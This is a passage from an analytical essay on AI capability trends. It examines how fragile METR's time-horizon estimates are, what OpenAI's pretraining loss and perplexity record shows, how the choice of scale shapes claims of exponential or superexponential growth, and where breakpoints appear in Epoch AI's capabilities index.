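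Estimates of curvature are more fragile, because they depend on how the ends of the record compare with the middle. Given the release dates of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used, GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.50 in a straight-line fit to the log horizons. Adding a squared term raises this to 0.78, compared with 0.28 for the newest model. Overestimating GPT-2's horizon would therefore bend the fitted curve upwards.

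GPT-2 is also among the least comparable models. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR couldn't run it with the same software as later models and filled in many of its results as zeros. GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested a substitute and gave it GPT-3's release date. Leaving these models out is reasonable but removes most of the years in the record, and if they are kept, any conclusion about whether growth has accelerated depends largely on two doubtful points.

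The choice of tasks also affects the trend's curvature. METR's January 2026 revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which are in the middle of the record, by 35% and 57%. It raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, and left those for the oldest models unchanged. Together, these changes add an upward bend, and METR noted that the combined trend looked slightly less straight than before. METR thought the new tasks probably had a somewhat different mix of difficulties. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from a change in what METR was measuring.

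A few tasks can have a large effect on the longest time-horizon estimates. In a research note for METR, Barry recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to about seven. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those problems. Repeated runs also have correlated errors. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

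The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Barry found that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40% but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so the error can be mistaken for acceleration.

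Saturation makes this worse. Once an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to half, so the estimated horizon depends partly on short tasks. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its performance. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which pushed the 50% point further out. Correcting a separate statistical mistake in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

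These corrections overlap, so they can't be added together. But lowering the latest model's time horizon from 12 hours to seven or eight removes about two months of growth at the recent pace, enough to affect whether the last few points bend upwards. It doesn't remove the faster growth since 2024, which also appears in other measures of AI capability.

Adding longer tasks in November 2026 reduced the saturation but changed the mix of tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement and has no automatic score, and its staff found none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that on such tasks the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar"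 in a year. Those grades show progress, but they aren't on a scale that could distinguish exponential from superexponential growth.

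## OpenAI's pretraining loss and the choice of scale

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss can be used to track progress without tasks, human testers or success rates. It had fallen slowly for years and then much faster in 2026.

### Loss and perplexity

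In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. It is zero for a perfect predictor and 0.69 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half.

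Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Reasoning step by step before answering doesn't lower it either.

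### OpenAI's record

OpenAI kept a sample of its own codebase out of the models' training and measured all of them on it. Most of the losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the figure for the unreleased model comes from a Taiwanese report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or event |
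|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model begins to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.732 | 2.08 | Unreleased model |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released fourteen months later.

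Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. There is some evidence of the feedback this would require. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent had contributed to pretraining research.

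The loss thresholds are harder to rely on, because knowing one does little to help predict the next. OpenAI learned that a loss of 0.76 mattered for mathematics only after a model had reached it, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, takes the pretraining losses OpenAI had published for 13 models and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

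METR left the unreleased model out of the fit. This seems sensible, because OpenAI's chart plots models by release or evaluation date, and a company can evaluate a model long before releasing it. Mixing the two kinds of date could make the latest progress look too fast.

The acceleration is surprising because, as Cotra and Denain note, standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the best-known version, from a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, in which loss follows a power law in computing power. If the exponent is -0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 0.90 falls to 0.80 and then to 0.71, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. If computing power grows exponentially, loss should therefore fall more and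 more slowly.

The figure of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the early slope, is so small. GPT-3.5's loss is 0.08 higher than GPT-4's, and the early line takes more than three and a half years to fall that much. Without GPT-3.5, the early slope could be close to zero and the ratio far larger.

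A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the early slope. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and the loss per token would rise by about 5%. At a loss of 0.91, this increase would offset about two years of progress at the early rate and make the later bend look sharper than it was.

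Keeping only record-setting models, as METR does for time horizons, would probably make the bend gentler. Part of the improvement would then appear more than a year earlier, with GPT-4.5, and the weaker models that followed it would drop out.

### One trend on several scales

Suppose loss falls by 0.05 every year, so it forms a straight line on an ordinary plot. Perplexity then falls by 4.9% every year, which is an exponential decline.

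A third option is to plot the computing power that an older training method would have needed to reach the same loss. If the older method's loss falls as C^(−α), where C is computing power, the amount it needs to go from a loss of L₀ to L grows by a factor of

(L₀/L)^(1/α)

The table uses α = 0.05. Its last column assumes a loss floor of 0.5, because some tokens, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, are unpredictable even in principle. In that column, the power is adjusted to give the same growth in the first year.

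| Year | Loss | Perplexity | Older method's compute, no floor | Older method's compute, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.34 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 38 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.01 | 152 | 378 |

Without a floor on the loss, annual growth in the compute the older method would need to match the new one rises from 3.1-fold to 4.0-fold. This growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent B equal to α and a singularity in year 18, when the loss would reach zero. The singularity means only that no amount of compute would let the older method match the new one. With a floor of 0.5, annual growth rises to 6.8-fold and the singularity comes in year 8. The same model improvements can therefore appear as a straight line, an exponential decline or a hyperbola.

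A sudden break depends less on the choice of scale than the shape of the curve on either side of it does. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the break stays in February 2026 and the ratio of the slopes stays at 7.1. A change of scale can remove a gradual bend, because any single rising curve is straight on some scale.

Converting OpenAI's record in this way suggests that the flat years may be as unusual as the steep months. With α = 0.05 and a loss near 0.90, the early slope corresponds to 1.6-fold annual growth in the older method's compute, and the later slope to about 32-fold. But the average from GPT-4 to the unreleased model is only a little over threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given performance halved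 about every eight months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year from better methods alone. On this reading, OpenAI put little of its progress into pretraining for almost three years and then caught up.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this reading some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before that year while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

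The conversion is rough because OpenAI's code may follow a power other than 0.05, and because the compute that a new method saves can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. The older method's compute therefore has no single value, especially at sizes where nobody used that method.

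### When a natural unit exists

Whether a quantity grows exponentially is a factual question when it has a natural unit, a true zero and amounts that add up. Population is one example, since two villages of 500 people have as many inhabitants as one of 1,000. Counting people in thousands or plotting the population on a log scale doesn't change its percentage growth rate.

Loss does have a natural unit when it measures how well a model compresses text. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. A million tokens of the test code would take up about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss and 132 at the unreleased model's, a saving of 20%. This measure is as objective as a population count. But people mostly want to know what a model can do, and no theory relates kilobytes saved to ability, so calling the trend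 in ability exponential is a choice of scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Since zero is arbitrary, percentage growth in the index is meaningless. In logistic models of the kind Epoch AI uses for a related mathematics index, the chance of success depends on the difference between an AI model's ability θ and the question's difficulty. Reporting e^θ instead of θ, and converting the difficulties the same way, leaves every predicted score unchanged but turns a linear trend into an exponential one.

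### Breaks in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI first tested the index for a breakpoint with data up to the end of 2025. The test found that the best score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A similar test found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on forecasts of four measures of capability six months ahead. On three measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two separate lines forecast best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the test gives good evidence of acceleration but doesn't identify its form. On the fourth measure, where models had only five attempts at unusual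 machine-learning problems and no external tools, a single straight line did best.

The choice of scale also matters for the time horizons. Epoch AI fitted its exponential curve to their logarithms, so the curve is a double exponential in hours.

Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the record score on its index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for earlier models. The trend lines were fitted to 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively. The index shows no second break in February 2026. The record rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the trend line was two points above its score.

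The index bent in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and stayed straight in 2026, when the loss bent. Techkoll reports that Kaplan attributes the first mismatch to large-scale reinforcement learning, which raised ECI scores greatly while barely changing the loss. To explain the second, three METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as chains of reasoning, as well as in how well they predict. If OpenAI's newer models improved more in prediction and less in using long outputs, the loss could bend while the index stayed straight. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring the two skills separately.

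The index also combines companies that sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread that includes posts from later years, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. It describes each company's progress as roughly linear before and after its one speedup.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, at about a twofold speed-up since October 2025 with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the public figures and found that a one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times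 as steep also fit them well.

### A bend in the last few points

A bend that depends on a few final points is as fragile as one that depends on a few early points, because points at both ends of a record have high leverage. In the seven-point cubic example, raising the last observation by one unit raises the forecast at x = 6 by 7.5 units, more than twice the effect of the first observation, because the forecast extends from that end. Recent points are usually measured better than ancient ones, but forecasts are also more sensitive to them.

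In METR's fit, the later line depends on fewer than ten models, all made by one company within about nine months, so their errors are probably correlated. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, for instance, loss on code could fall for all of them without an equal improvement elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

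More models would help distinguish a one-time gain from lasting acceleration. The table starts from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 and shows the loss OpenAI's best model would reach if loss fell at its early rate, at its new rate, or at a rate that doubled steadily over the next year.

| Time from November 2026 | One-time gain | New steady rate | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
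| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Six more months of data could reveal a one-time gain, but distinguishing a steady rate from continuing acceleration would probably take about a year. Even the steady rate couldn't last long, since it would bring the loss to zero in under five years. The forecast for OpenAI's next threshold depends heavily on which path the loss follows. At the new rate, loss would enter the 0.68–0.70 window in less than three months, but at the early rate it would take almost a year and a half.

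Some useful data may already exist. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the tokenizer problem. Testing on a second text, preferably not code, would show whether the improvement was general. Companies could also report when each model finished pretraining, since release dates partly reflect business decisions.
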